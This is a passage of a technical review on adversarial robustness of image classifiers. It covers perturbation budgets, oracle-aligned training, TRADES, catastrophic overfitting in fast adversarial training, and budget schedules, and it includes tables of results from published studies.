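At much larger distances, a classifier can keep its answer after an image has stopped showing anything recognisable. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual constraint by requiring the attack to move an image at least a given distance while the network kept its correct label. At an ℓ2 distance of 16 on CIFAR-10, which is 32 times the usual budget, the attacked network still labelled every image correctly with nearly full confidence. A second network labelled only 48.5% of them correctly. In a pilot, five people also did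 worse than the attacked network, though five is too few for a reliable rate. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success, and a detector based on the energy score flagged none of the images.

### Measured distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, appear to provide evidence for the other side. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, and half that distance, after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

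| Dataset | Usual budget, per Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

In each case the distance is more than twice the budget, so the balls around images of different classes don't overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy then exists, one that gives any input the class of the nearest point in the data. Suppose every pair of classes is at least 2r apart and an attack moves an image of a frog by less than r. The result is within r of a frog image and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier still labels it a frog. They conclude that current training methods,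 not these datasets, cause the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The proof requires the gap to hold for every image the distribution could produce. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the available samples and that closer pairs might exist. Even if the gap holds across the whole distribution, the theorem guarantees only that a classifier can keep the original label throughout the ball, not that people would agree with that label.

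If a 3 and a 5 in MNIST are 0.737 apart, balls of radius 0.3 around them don't touch. But people might stop seeing a 3 after a distance of 0.25 on the straight path to the 5. An attack with a budget of 0.3 could then make an image that people call a 5 although it is still closer to the 3. Such images are rare or absent in MNIST, whose digits are centred and straightened, so measuring the distances between its examples doesn't detect them. This is how Tramèr and colleagues could change 21% of labels at 0.3 in a dataset where the classes are more than 0.6 apart.

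### Choosing a budget by dataset or by image

Half the smallest distance between classes is an upper limit on the budget, but the safe value can be much lower. For CIFAR-10 the limit is about 27/255, yet Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of invalid images at 8/255. A budget of 8/255 is less than a third of the limit for CIFAR-10 but about two thirds of the limit for SVHN, so using it for both datasets is hard to justify by distance alone.

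Some datasets have almost no gap between classes. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that the classes were fully separated in eight. In two others, separating the classes required removing 21% and 32% of the examples, because nearly identical inputs had different labels.

A more direct test would be to attack images at several budgets and ask people to label the results. The attacks should target a robust network, because the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that attacks on a standard network would rarely change people's labels, which would make almost any moderate budget look safe.

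Even a well-chosen budget for a dataset will be wrong for some of its images. At a budget of 0.3, about a quarter of the handmade MNIST digits had changed class, while at 0.4 about an eighth still hadn't met the 70% criterion. Setting a budget for each image would require an estimate of ε*(x), which can't be obtained from the norm. A better measure of distance might provide one, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

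The remaining options are approximations. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark and suggest the same could be done during training. Another approach is to train with the larger ball and try to account for the labels that have changed.

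## CIFAR-10 classifiers trained at 8/255 and at 16/255

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, 2022) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual 8/255. At that size, some perturbations barely change how an image looks, while others start to turn it into a different class. The researchers first ran existing methods at the larger budget, and all of them lost clean accuracy. They then designed a method that trains differently on the two kinds of perturbation.

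### Existing methods at twice the budget

The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a small standard image network. GAMA, run here for 100 steps, is a gradient attack nearly as strong as AutoAttack. Square, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help the attack.

| Training method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
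|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% | 18.87% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% | 24.16% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% | 25.07% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% | 29.47% |

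PGD here means the original training method of Mądry and colleagues. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) is TRADES with an extra step that shifts the network's weights to raise the loss before each update. FAT (Friendly Adversarial Training) stops some attacks early.

With PGD training, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and raised accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by 11 points. If every input were either clean or attacked in this way, the network trained at 16/255 would be more accurate overall only when more than about 60% of inputs were attacked.

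The network trained at 16/255 was also slightly less accurate against attacks at 8/255, but only because it misclassified so many clean images. Of the clean images it got right, it still got 71% right under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 60% for the network trained at 8/255.

Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 10/255 loses less clean accuracy per point of robustness gained at 16/255 than raising it to 16/255. PGD training at 10/255 gave 79.38% clean accuracy, 48.68% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 18.18% under GAMA at 16/255. Compared with training at 8/255, this is a gain of 2.4 points at 16/255 and a loss of 1.7 points of clean accuracy, with no loss at 8/255. Raising the budget from 10/255 to 16/255 gains another 8.6 points at 16/255 but loses another 14.5 points of clean accuracy.

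### Why TRADES lost robustness at the larger budget

TRADES, a method from 2019, minimises the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times a penalty for any difference between the network's class probabilities on the clean and perturbed images. Its attack looks for the perturbation that makes this difference largest, and a larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. With p(x) for the class probabilities, the loss is

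$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),\,y\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

TRADES works well at the standard budget of 8/255. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports higher robust accuracy for TRADES than for PGD training under most choices of attack loss. When trained at 16/255, however, TRADES did worse on every measure in the table. Training on larger perturbations made the network less able to withstand them, nearly halving its accuracy under GAMA at 16/255.

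The clean-image term in the TRADES loss may explain why TRADES kept ten points more clean accuracy than PGD at 16/255. PGD training fits the network only to perturbed images, so the network has to adapt to whatever the larger ball contains, while TRADES can preserve clean accuracy by letting the penalty grow. But the term doesn't explain why TRADES lost five points of clean accuracy compared with its own 8/255 run.

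A weak training attack is a more likely cause. Addepalli and colleagues note that maximising the KL divergence gives a weaker attack than maximising the cross-entropy. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack needs a small random perturbation to start. If it then misses the worst perturbations in the larger ball, the network never trains on them.

Two further runs support this explanation. The first trained a version of AWP at 8/255 and moved to 16/255 for only the last five epochs (passes through the training data). It reached 75.28% clean accuracy and 22.61% under GAMA at 16/255, both higher than AWP trained at 16/255 throughout. The second used a stripped-down version of the researchers' own method, which amounts to AWP at a fixed 16/255 with a cross-entropy attack. Its clean accuracy of 71.64% almost exactly matched that of ordinary AWP, but its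 25.91% under GAMA at 16/255 was ten points higher than ordinary AWP's.

This second run also differed from ordinary AWP in some other settings, so it does not isolate the effect of the attack loss. When the researchers put the KL divergence back into their full method, which raises the budget gradually, accuracy at 16/255 fell by only 1.6 points. The damage probably comes from combining the weaker attack with a large budget from the start. Whatever the cause, a TRADES-style loss can gain robustness from a larger budget if the rest of training is set up for it.

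Another possible cause is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead an attack and make the network look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES sometimes causes masking, more often when β is small. The sign was that Square, which doesn't use gradients, fooled the network more often than PGD, which does. For the TRADES network trained at 16/255, the gradient-based attack GAMA succeeded more often than Square, though this doesn't rule out masking earlier in training.

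### The frog that comes to look like a deer

Addepalli and colleagues blame the lost clean accuracy on wrong labels. In their example, an attack at 16/255 makes a CIFAR-10 frog look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training still labels the image "frog", so the network learns to ignore some of the features it uses to recognise deer and does worse on real deer.

This fits the PGD results, but not the drop in TRADES's robust accuracy at 16/255. Robust accuracy is measured against the original label, so a network that had learned to classify deer-like frogs as "frog" would score higher at 16/255, whatever its accuracy on clean images.

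To describe the problem, the researchers use the word "oracle" for the label a person would give an image, written O(x). They divide the ball S(x) around an image into two sets:

$$OI(x)=\{\hat x\in S(x): O(\hat x)=O(x)\} \qquad OS(x)=\{\hat x\in S(x): O(\hat x)\neq O(x)\}$$

The oracle-invariant set OI(x) contains every image in the ball that people would still give the original label, and the oracle-sensitive set OS(x) contains those they would label differently. Both sets depend only on the image, the budget and people's judgment, whereas the invariance-based and sensitivity-based examples of Tramèr and colleagues also depend on a particular classifier's output.

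An ideal classifier would keep its answer throughout OI(x) and change it to match people's in OS(x). Addepalli and colleagues place no requirement on the classifier where people can't name a class.

For CIFAR-10, they assume that OS(x) is empty at 8/255. They consider 32/255 too large to be useful, because many attacked images change class, and 16/255 a "moderate" budget at which both sets matter. They based these judgments on looking at attacked images, not on a labelling experiment. The assumption about 8/255 now looks too generous, because Bartoldson and colleagues later judged that AutoAttack at that budget had made 7.3% of the test set invalid.

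The researchers recognised that one budget doesn't suit every image. They suggest that low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, and show examples from CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN. Many SVHN images have low contrast, so the researchers treat 4/255 as the imperceptible budget for that dataset and 12/255 as the moderate one.

### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

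People can't label every perturbed image during training, so Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) relies on two attacks that tend to produce the two kinds of image.

OA-AT uses an ordinary gradient attack for oracle-sensitive images, because attacks on a robust network tend to add features of another class. Experiments with human viewers by Gaziv and colleagues also suggest this. For oracle-invariant images, OA-AT adds a penalty for visible change, measured by LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which measures how far apart two images' internal features are in a neural network. Square would be a natural choice for these images, but it needs about 5,000 queries per image, far too many for training.

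For a ResNet-18 with a final budget of 16/255, training runs for 110 epochs:

1. The budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then rises steadily, reaching 16/255 in the last epoch.
2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, three quarters of the way through, every batch gets ordinary adversarial training. The attack maximises the cross-entropy, and the loss is the TRADES loss with AWP's extra weight step.
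3. After that, batches alternate. In one, the attack maximises CE − λ·LPIPS(x, x+δ), and the network learns to give the perturbed image the same prediction as the clean one. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1.
4. In the other, the attack maximises the cross-entropy within a ball of radius 24/255, larger than the final budget, which gives a strongly perturbed image x + δ̂. The training procedure then clips δ̂ to the current budget to get δ̃, and fits the prediction on x + δ̃ to a mixed target:

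$$\alpha\,p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x+\hat\delta)$$

The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8 over the last quarter of training, while β rises from 1.5 to 3.

Suppose the network gives a clean frog image probabilities of 0.90 for frog and 0.05 for deer, and gives the strongly perturbed version 0.20 and 0.70. With α = 0.8, the target for the milder perturbation is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76 for frog, and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.18 for deer. The network is still trained to predict frog, but with less confidence and a higher probability for deer. Because α never drops below 0.8, the target never moves more than a fifth of the way from the clean prediction towards the prediction on the strongly perturbed image.

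The LPIPS penalty needs a suitable network and a suitable weight, λ. Addepalli and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network could separate class-changing perturbations from noise-like ones, but AlexNet, the network usually used to compute LPIPS, could not. They therefore compute LPIPS with a running average of the classifier they are training. They also prove that some λ always yields an oracle-invariant image, but the proof lets λ grow without limit, and a large enough λ would stop the attack from changing the image at all, so they set λ by trial. At λ = 1, the attacked images looked like the originals and the attack still worked, but at λ = 2, the network classified the images in their examples correctly.

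### Results at both budgets

The researchers compared OA-AT with AWP, the strongest earlier method in their tests, on networks with similar clean accuracy. The gradient-free column combines two attacks, Square and RayS, the second of which needs only the network's predicted labels.

| Network | Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Gradient-free at 16/255 | AutoAttack at 16/255 |
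|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% | 19.23% |
| ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% | 22.05% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% | 23.11% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% | 26.57% |

OA-AT gained one or two points at 8/255 and about three points under AutoAttack at 16/255, with almost no change in clean accuracy. It took no longer to train than AWP. Across three ResNet-18 runs, the standard deviation was below 0.2 points on every reported measure, so gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

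Accuracy also improved on SVHN, rising from 91.91% to 94.61% on clean images and from 30.31% to 33.63% under AutoAttack at 12/255. The larger CIFAR-10 network also did better against attacks in a norm not used in training, scoring 34.54% against ℓ2 attacks of radius 1, up from 28.86% with AWP.

The larger network also used AutoAugment, which adds varied versions of the training images, and the AWP baseline did not. That could have made the comparison unfair, but AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy when the researchers tried it with AWP.

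A ResNet-18 trained with PGD at 16/255 was more robust than OA-AT at that budget. It scored 26.73% under GAMA, compared with 22.73% for OA-AT, and 32.25% under Square, compared with 31.16%. OA-AT had 15 points more clean accuracy and did better at 8/255, so most users would prefer it despite its lower robustness at 16/255.

### Where the gains come from

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. All the networks in this table are ResNet-18s.

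| Version | Clean accuracy | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |
| Without the LPIPS penalty | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
| Without the mixed target | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
| Without either | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Without either, budget fixed at 16/255 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |

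Raising the budget gradually recovers 5.5 points of clean accuracy, and the LPIPS penalty and the mixed target together recover another 3.1. The gradual schedule may also reduce the number of wrong labels, since the network is given perturbations above 12/255 only in the last quarter of training. So we can't tell from these figures how much of the original drop in accuracy came from wrong labels, such as "frog" on an image that looked like a deer.

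The two oracle-related parts raise accuracy at 8/255 by about a point but lower it at 16/255. The researchers would want some loss under GAMA, because a gradient attack at 16/255 may change an image's true class, and a classifier that agrees with people should then change its answer. The drop in accuracy under Square, from 32.01% to 31.16%, is harder to explain this way because Square's images are supposed to keep their class.

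On the larger network, removing only the LPIPS penalty lowered accuracy under Square from 36.93% to 36.68% and clean accuracy by 1.9 points. There is therefore good evidence that these parts improve clean accuracy, but almost none that they improve robustness to label-preserving perturbations at 16/255.

The choice of LPIPS doesn't seem critical. The researchers replaced it with a second network they had trained to recognise when a perturbation matches the image it came from, and got similar results, with 80.56% clean accuracy and 31.17% accuracy under the Square attack.

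### The network's answer in place of a person's

The mixed target uses the network's prediction on a strongly perturbed image in place of the label a person would give it. This is risky because the attack produced that image to make the network wrong. If the network classifies an attacked frog as a deer, the image may now show a deer, or the network may have made a mistake. If it is a mistake, the mixed target trains the network to repeat part of it.

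In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 72% of the images that fooled their robust network at 8/255 still fitted the original label, so the network was wrong about them. Most labellers agreed with the network's new answer on only about 11% of the images.

OA-AT uses a radius of 24/255 for this purpose, and the guide should be better there because more images really will have changed class. In the OA-AT experiments, a larger radius for the reference attack gave a more reliable stand-in for human judgment, but clipping a perturbation from a very large ball back to the current budget left a weak attack, so an intermediate radius worked best. The researchers did not collect human labels for the perturbed images, so nobody knows how often the network and people would agree at 24/255.

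The LPIPS penalty has a similar weakness because it uses the averaged copy of the network to measure how visible a change is. If the network is insensitive to a change that people notice, the attack can make that change with little penalty.

A bad substitute label does limited damage, because the mixed target appears only in alternate batches of the last quarter of training and moves by at most a fifth. When the researchers lowered α further, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell.

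### Gradient-free attacks as the test at 16/255

At 8/255, Addepalli and colleagues test with the strongest attacks available. At 16/255, they mainly measure accuracy under Square and RayS, because these attacks don't use the network's gradients and so tend not to add features of another class to the image. This avoids penalising a classifier for predicting the class that people also see in the perturbed image.

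But a gradient-free attack may also fail because it searches less well. The larger OA-AT network's accuracy at 16/255 was 35.31% under the gradient-free attacks and 26.57% under AutoAttack. The gap of almost nine points comes from images that the network classified correctly under the gradient-free attacks but not under AutoAttack. Some of these images may have changed class under AutoAttack, while others are ordinary failures that Square and RayS missed. Only human labels could separate the two, so 35.31% is best read as an upper bound on robustness to label-preserving perturbations.

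OA-AT ranks above AWP under both kinds of attack. The choice of attack matters more in the comparison with PGD training at 16/255, where OA-AT trails by 4.0 points under GAMA but only 1.1 under Square.

The researchers also argue that the gains are genuine because OA-AT's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast test images, which they believe keep their class at larger budgets. They would expect this pattern if the method helps on oracle-invariant images in particular, but the argument relies on their untested link between contrast and human labels.

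They also checked for gradient masking, which would make the gradient attacks unreliable, and found no evidence of it. Accuracy fell to zero as the budget of a PGD attack grew, as expected without masking. At 8/255, the ResNet-18 kept 56.15% accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps but 50.88% under AutoAttack, so even a long PGD run was weaker than AutoAttack.

### Robust accuracy since 2022

Other methods have since surpassed these results at 8/255. In April 2026, RobustBench, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, ranked the larger OA-AT network 39th, with 58.04% robust accuracy. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

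Two results have appeared to go higher. MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network's internal features, raised that network's AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered it to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. Of the three AutoAttack figures, this is the highest that no stronger attack has yet lowered, but it does not appear on the April 2026 leaderboard.

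The models behind these gains were still trained at 8/255 with the TRADES loss. The main change was the amount of training data, which now includes tens or hundreds of millions of generated images, though the networks were also larger and trained for longer. Nearly all the entries ranked above OA-AT used additional real or generated images, while OA-AT used neither.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the data directly, using a smaller transformer and a 40-step PGD attack:

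| Share of generated images in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated data raised clean accuracy and robust accuracy by about 17 points each. Transformers need more data than the convolutional networks that Addepalli and colleagues used, so the effect on a ResNet-18 would probably be smaller. Even so, much of the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 seems to come from having only 50,000 training images. Changing β had a much smaller effect. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, and AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

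*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also uses TRADES at 8/255 with generated images. It adds a term that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of the image generator, and reports consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy. More computing power alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap to human accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing it with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 AI training chips.

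Results at 16/255 are much scarcer, partly because the leaderboard's ℓ∞ ranking for CIFAR-10 uses only 8/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, with ten-step PGD training had a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The 16/255 result is close to the 22.05% that OA-AT reached with a similar network in 2022, and below the 26.57% of the larger OA-AT network.

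The sixteen-point rise at 8/255 since OA-AT has no known counterpart at 16/255. Generated images might well help there too, but they would not prevent a perturbation of that size from making a frog look like a deer.

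## Attack steps and schedules in classifier training

The radius of the ball limits how far an attack can move an image, and the attack's steps determine how thoroughly it searches within that limit. Training at a large radius can fail because the perturbations are too hard to learn from, or because an attack with few steps stops finding the harmful ones. In the second case, training runs smoothly but produces a network with no robustness.

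### From one step to forty

The attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) compared it with longer attacks by training a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the table, a pass is one forward and one backward run through the network, and the count includes the pass that updates the weights.

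| Training attack | Passes per batch | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 92.94% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1 step (FGSM) | 2 | 83.80% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 2 steps of 4/255 | 3 | 83.78% | 46.86% | 42.30% |
| 10 steps of 2/255 | 11 | 79.37% | 50.60% | 46.15% |

The second attack step raises accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 42%. Going from two steps to ten adds another 3.9 points, but it requires 3.7 times as many passes and lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points.

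Some of that last change may come from the step size, which also differed. Both attacks start at a random point in the ball. Two steps of 4/255 can move a pixel value by at most 8/255, half the width of the ball, so a value that starts in the half farther from the edge it is moving toward can't reach that edge. If the gradient's sign stays the same, the final perturbation averages 6/255. Ten steps of 2/255 can reach either edge from any starting point. The two-step network therefore trained on somewhat smaller perturbations, which would by itself raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

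In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 with 10 to 40 attack steps of size ε/6. The number of steps barely changed the network's robustness to PGD. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the ball, so longer attacks could gain little. Step size mattered more, and with 20 steps, sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the best results.

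Extra attack steps can help more on other datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, Teymourian and colleagues measured 40.84% accuracy under AutoAttack after two-step training and 50.70% after ten-step training. This gap of almost ten points is more than twice the gap on CIFAR-10.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM relies on the loss rising at a nearly constant rate across the ball. That holds for a linear classifier, but in a deep network the loss can curve. Training with FGSM encourages such curvature because each update lowers the loss at the point where the full step lands, and the network can do this by bending the loss downwards there while leaving it high closer to the image.

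A one-dimensional example shows the result. Let s be the distance moved in the attack's direction, in units of 1/255, and suppose a two-class network has the loss

$$L(s) = 0.5 + 0.21\,s - 0.03\,s^2$$

| Distance s | Loss | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered image) | 0.50 | 61% |
| 3.5 (peak) | 0.87 | 42% |
| 8 (full FGSM step) | 0.26 | 77% |

The slope at s = 0 is 0.21, so a linear extrapolation predicts a loss of 2.18 at s = 8. The true loss there is 0.26, lower than for the unaltered image, because the step lands well beyond the peak. Training on that image does very little to correct the error at s = 3.5. PGD with steps of size 2 would move to s = 2 and then to s = 4, where the slope is negative, and then alternate between those two points. The network misclassifies the image at both.

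With a budget of 3, the full step would stop just short of the peak and find nearly the worst case. For a step of size s, the gap between the linear forecast and the true loss is 0.03s², so doubling the step quadruples the gap. One-step training is therefore more fragile with larger perturbation balls.

In catastrophic overfitting, this failure happens suddenly, often within a single epoch. Robustness to multi-step attacks collapses while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues tested an FGSM-trained network after its collapse and found 38% accuracy under an FGSM attack of size 3/255 and 91% at 5/255. Its accuracy under PGD was less than 0.2% at both sizes.

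In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed the same failure in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM from a random starting point, an early remedy that works only some of the time. Around epoch 91, the attack stopped fooling the network, and the network correctly classified the attacked versions of most images it had been getting wrong. The best checkpoint had 83.11% clean accuracy and 43.25% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while the final one had 90.41% and 1.23%.

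A few very hard images may help trigger the collapse. When Gui and colleagues discarded the attacked images with a loss above 4.5, about 500 out of 50,000, the final network kept 43.71% accuracy under PGD. Discarding only the images with a loss above 5, about 200, did not help. They suggest that the network memorises these few images instead of learning more general features.

### One-step training at four budgets

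Several methods are meant to prevent FGSM's collapse while keeping its compute low. N-FGSM adds random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value, takes a step of size ε, and leaves the result outside the ball if it lands there. MultiGrad makes three copies of each image with different random starts and changes only the pixel values where the three gradients agree in sign. ATAS gives each image its own step size. SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues propose, varies the step at random from one pixel value to the next and shortens it when the loss appears to curve.

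The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD, with the same budget for training and testing.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63% / 61.53% | 87.25% / 41.91% | 86.89% / 12.08% | 83.89% / 8.86% |
| MultiGrad | 87.56% / 66.49% | 80.64% / 48.22% | 73.50% / 36.65% | 74.87% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 87.40% / 66.44% | 79.05% / 48.73% | 69.36% / 37.54% | 61.20% / 29.23% |
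| SORA | 87.85% / 66.86% | 79.90% / 48.64% | 72.18% / 37.32% | 67.66% / 27.12% |

MultiGrad's clean accuracy falls as the budget rises to 12/255, which is the normal tradeoff for robustness. At 16/255, its clean accuracy rises slightly and its robustness disappears. Once the one-step attack fails, the altered images are easy to classify, so the network can fit them while keeping the fragile features that help on clean images. N-FGSM and SORA still produce hard images at 16/255, and their clean accuracy is close to the 65% that a similar network reached with PGD training at that budget.

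High clean accuracy with no robustness is therefore a sign of failure on CIFAR-10, but not on every dataset. On PathMNIST, the collapsed FGSM network had only 36.54% clean accuracy, compared with 88.20% for ordinary training. The collapsed network scored 80.81% under FGSM and about 2% under PGD, and a large gap between these two accuracies is the more dependable sign of failure.

Teymourian and colleagues also found an early warning of collapse that needs no extra passes, because it compares the gradient's direction before and after the attack step, and training already computes both gradients. In one FGSM run, the two directions began to diverge about 50 batches before the collapse was visible in the accuracies.

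### How N-FGSM and SORA avoid the collapse

N-FGSM works by spreading out the points where the attack lands. At ε = 8/255, the noise shifts each pixel by between −16/255 and 16/255, and the step adds 8/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign. The total shift in that direction is therefore between −8/255 and 24/255, so the network can't do well by lowering the loss only at one fixed distance.

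SORA starts with noise of up to ε and then draws each pixel value's step at random between zero and a maximum α*. To choose α*, it estimates where the loss peaks. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 0.21 at the image and −0.27 after a step of 8. It has dropped by 0.48, so on a quadratic curve it reaches zero after 8 × 0.21/0.48 = 3.5, exactly at the peak. For a real network, SORA uses

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right), \qquad v \approx \frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

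where g and g′ are the gradients before and after the step, and v is a running average over recent batches. If the gradient doesn't change, v is 1 and SORA takes the largest step, 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the step gets shorter only when v drops below about 0.68.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA almost always took the largest allowed step, so its protection must have come from the random variation. The adaptive step did matter on PathMNIST, where removing it lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

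Neither SORA nor N-FGSM really trains at the stated radius. With its largest step, SORA covers the same range as N-FGSM, and both methods change about half of the pixel values by more than 8/255 before clipping to the valid range. When Teymourian and colleagues raised SORA's largest step from 1.5ε to 2.5ε and left ε at 8/255, clean accuracy dropped from 83.97% to 75.87% and accuracy under PGD rose from 45.70% to 49.36%. A larger nominal budget would probably have much the same effect.

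AutoAttack tests at 8/255 confirm that both methods work on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM scored 43.95% and SORA 43.83%, a little over two points below ten-step training, with less than a fifth of the passes. Gui and colleagues measured 44.54% for N-FGSM in a longer training run. On PathMNIST, however, N-FGSM collapsed to 1.90% under AutoAttack, while SORA scored 35.54%.

The results at 12/255 and 16/255 come only from ten-step PGD. At 8/255, that attack gave scores almost five points higher than AutoAttack, so 29.23% and 27.12% probably overestimate robustness at 16/255.

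### Slow starts and unstable endings at large budgets

A stronger attack prevents the collapse, but training with a large budget is still hard. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at several budgets and recorded the gradients that update the weights. Early in training, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, and the network took longer to move away from its random starting weights. Late in training, the gradients shrank almost to zero without attacks, but with large budgets they stayed large and the weights kept moving.

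Liu and colleagues illustrate the cause with a classifier that has one weight θ and one input x = 1, and whose loss is log(1 + exp(θx)). The attack may shift x by up to ε. When θ is positive it raises x to 1 + ε, and when θ is negative it lowers x to 1 − ε. The worst perturbation therefore switches abruptly at θ = 0, and so does the slope of the attacked loss:

| Budget ε | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
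|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

The slope of the loss jumps by ε at θ = 0. At ε = 0.6, the slope is still positive for θ just below zero, so training can keep lowering the loss by making θ more negative, though more slowly than without an attack. At ε = 1.2, the loss rises on both sides of zero, so the best weight is zero and the classifier gives the same output for every input. Soft-thresholding likewise sets a weight to zero when the budget exceeds the feature's mean.

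Deep networks have many such switching points. Liu and colleagues moved a trained network's weights slightly in opposite directions and attacked the same images with each version. The two sets of perturbations were very different when the weights moved along the direction in which the loss curved most, but nearly the same when they moved along a random direction. The loss around the final weights also curved more sharply at larger budgets.

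Small networks can fail completely at large budgets. If every neuron in a layer outputs zero for every training image, no gradient gets past that layer, and the network is stuck giving every image the same answer.

### Raising the budget during training

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to start the budget at zero and raise it steadily to its final value. They tested the result with AutoPGD (AutoAttack's version of PGD) and Square.

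| Network and final budget | Schedule | Clean accuracy | AutoPGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 81.38% | 42.74% | 49.41% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linear rise | 81.45% | 44.31% | 50.34% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 71.75% | 41.82% | 45.63% |
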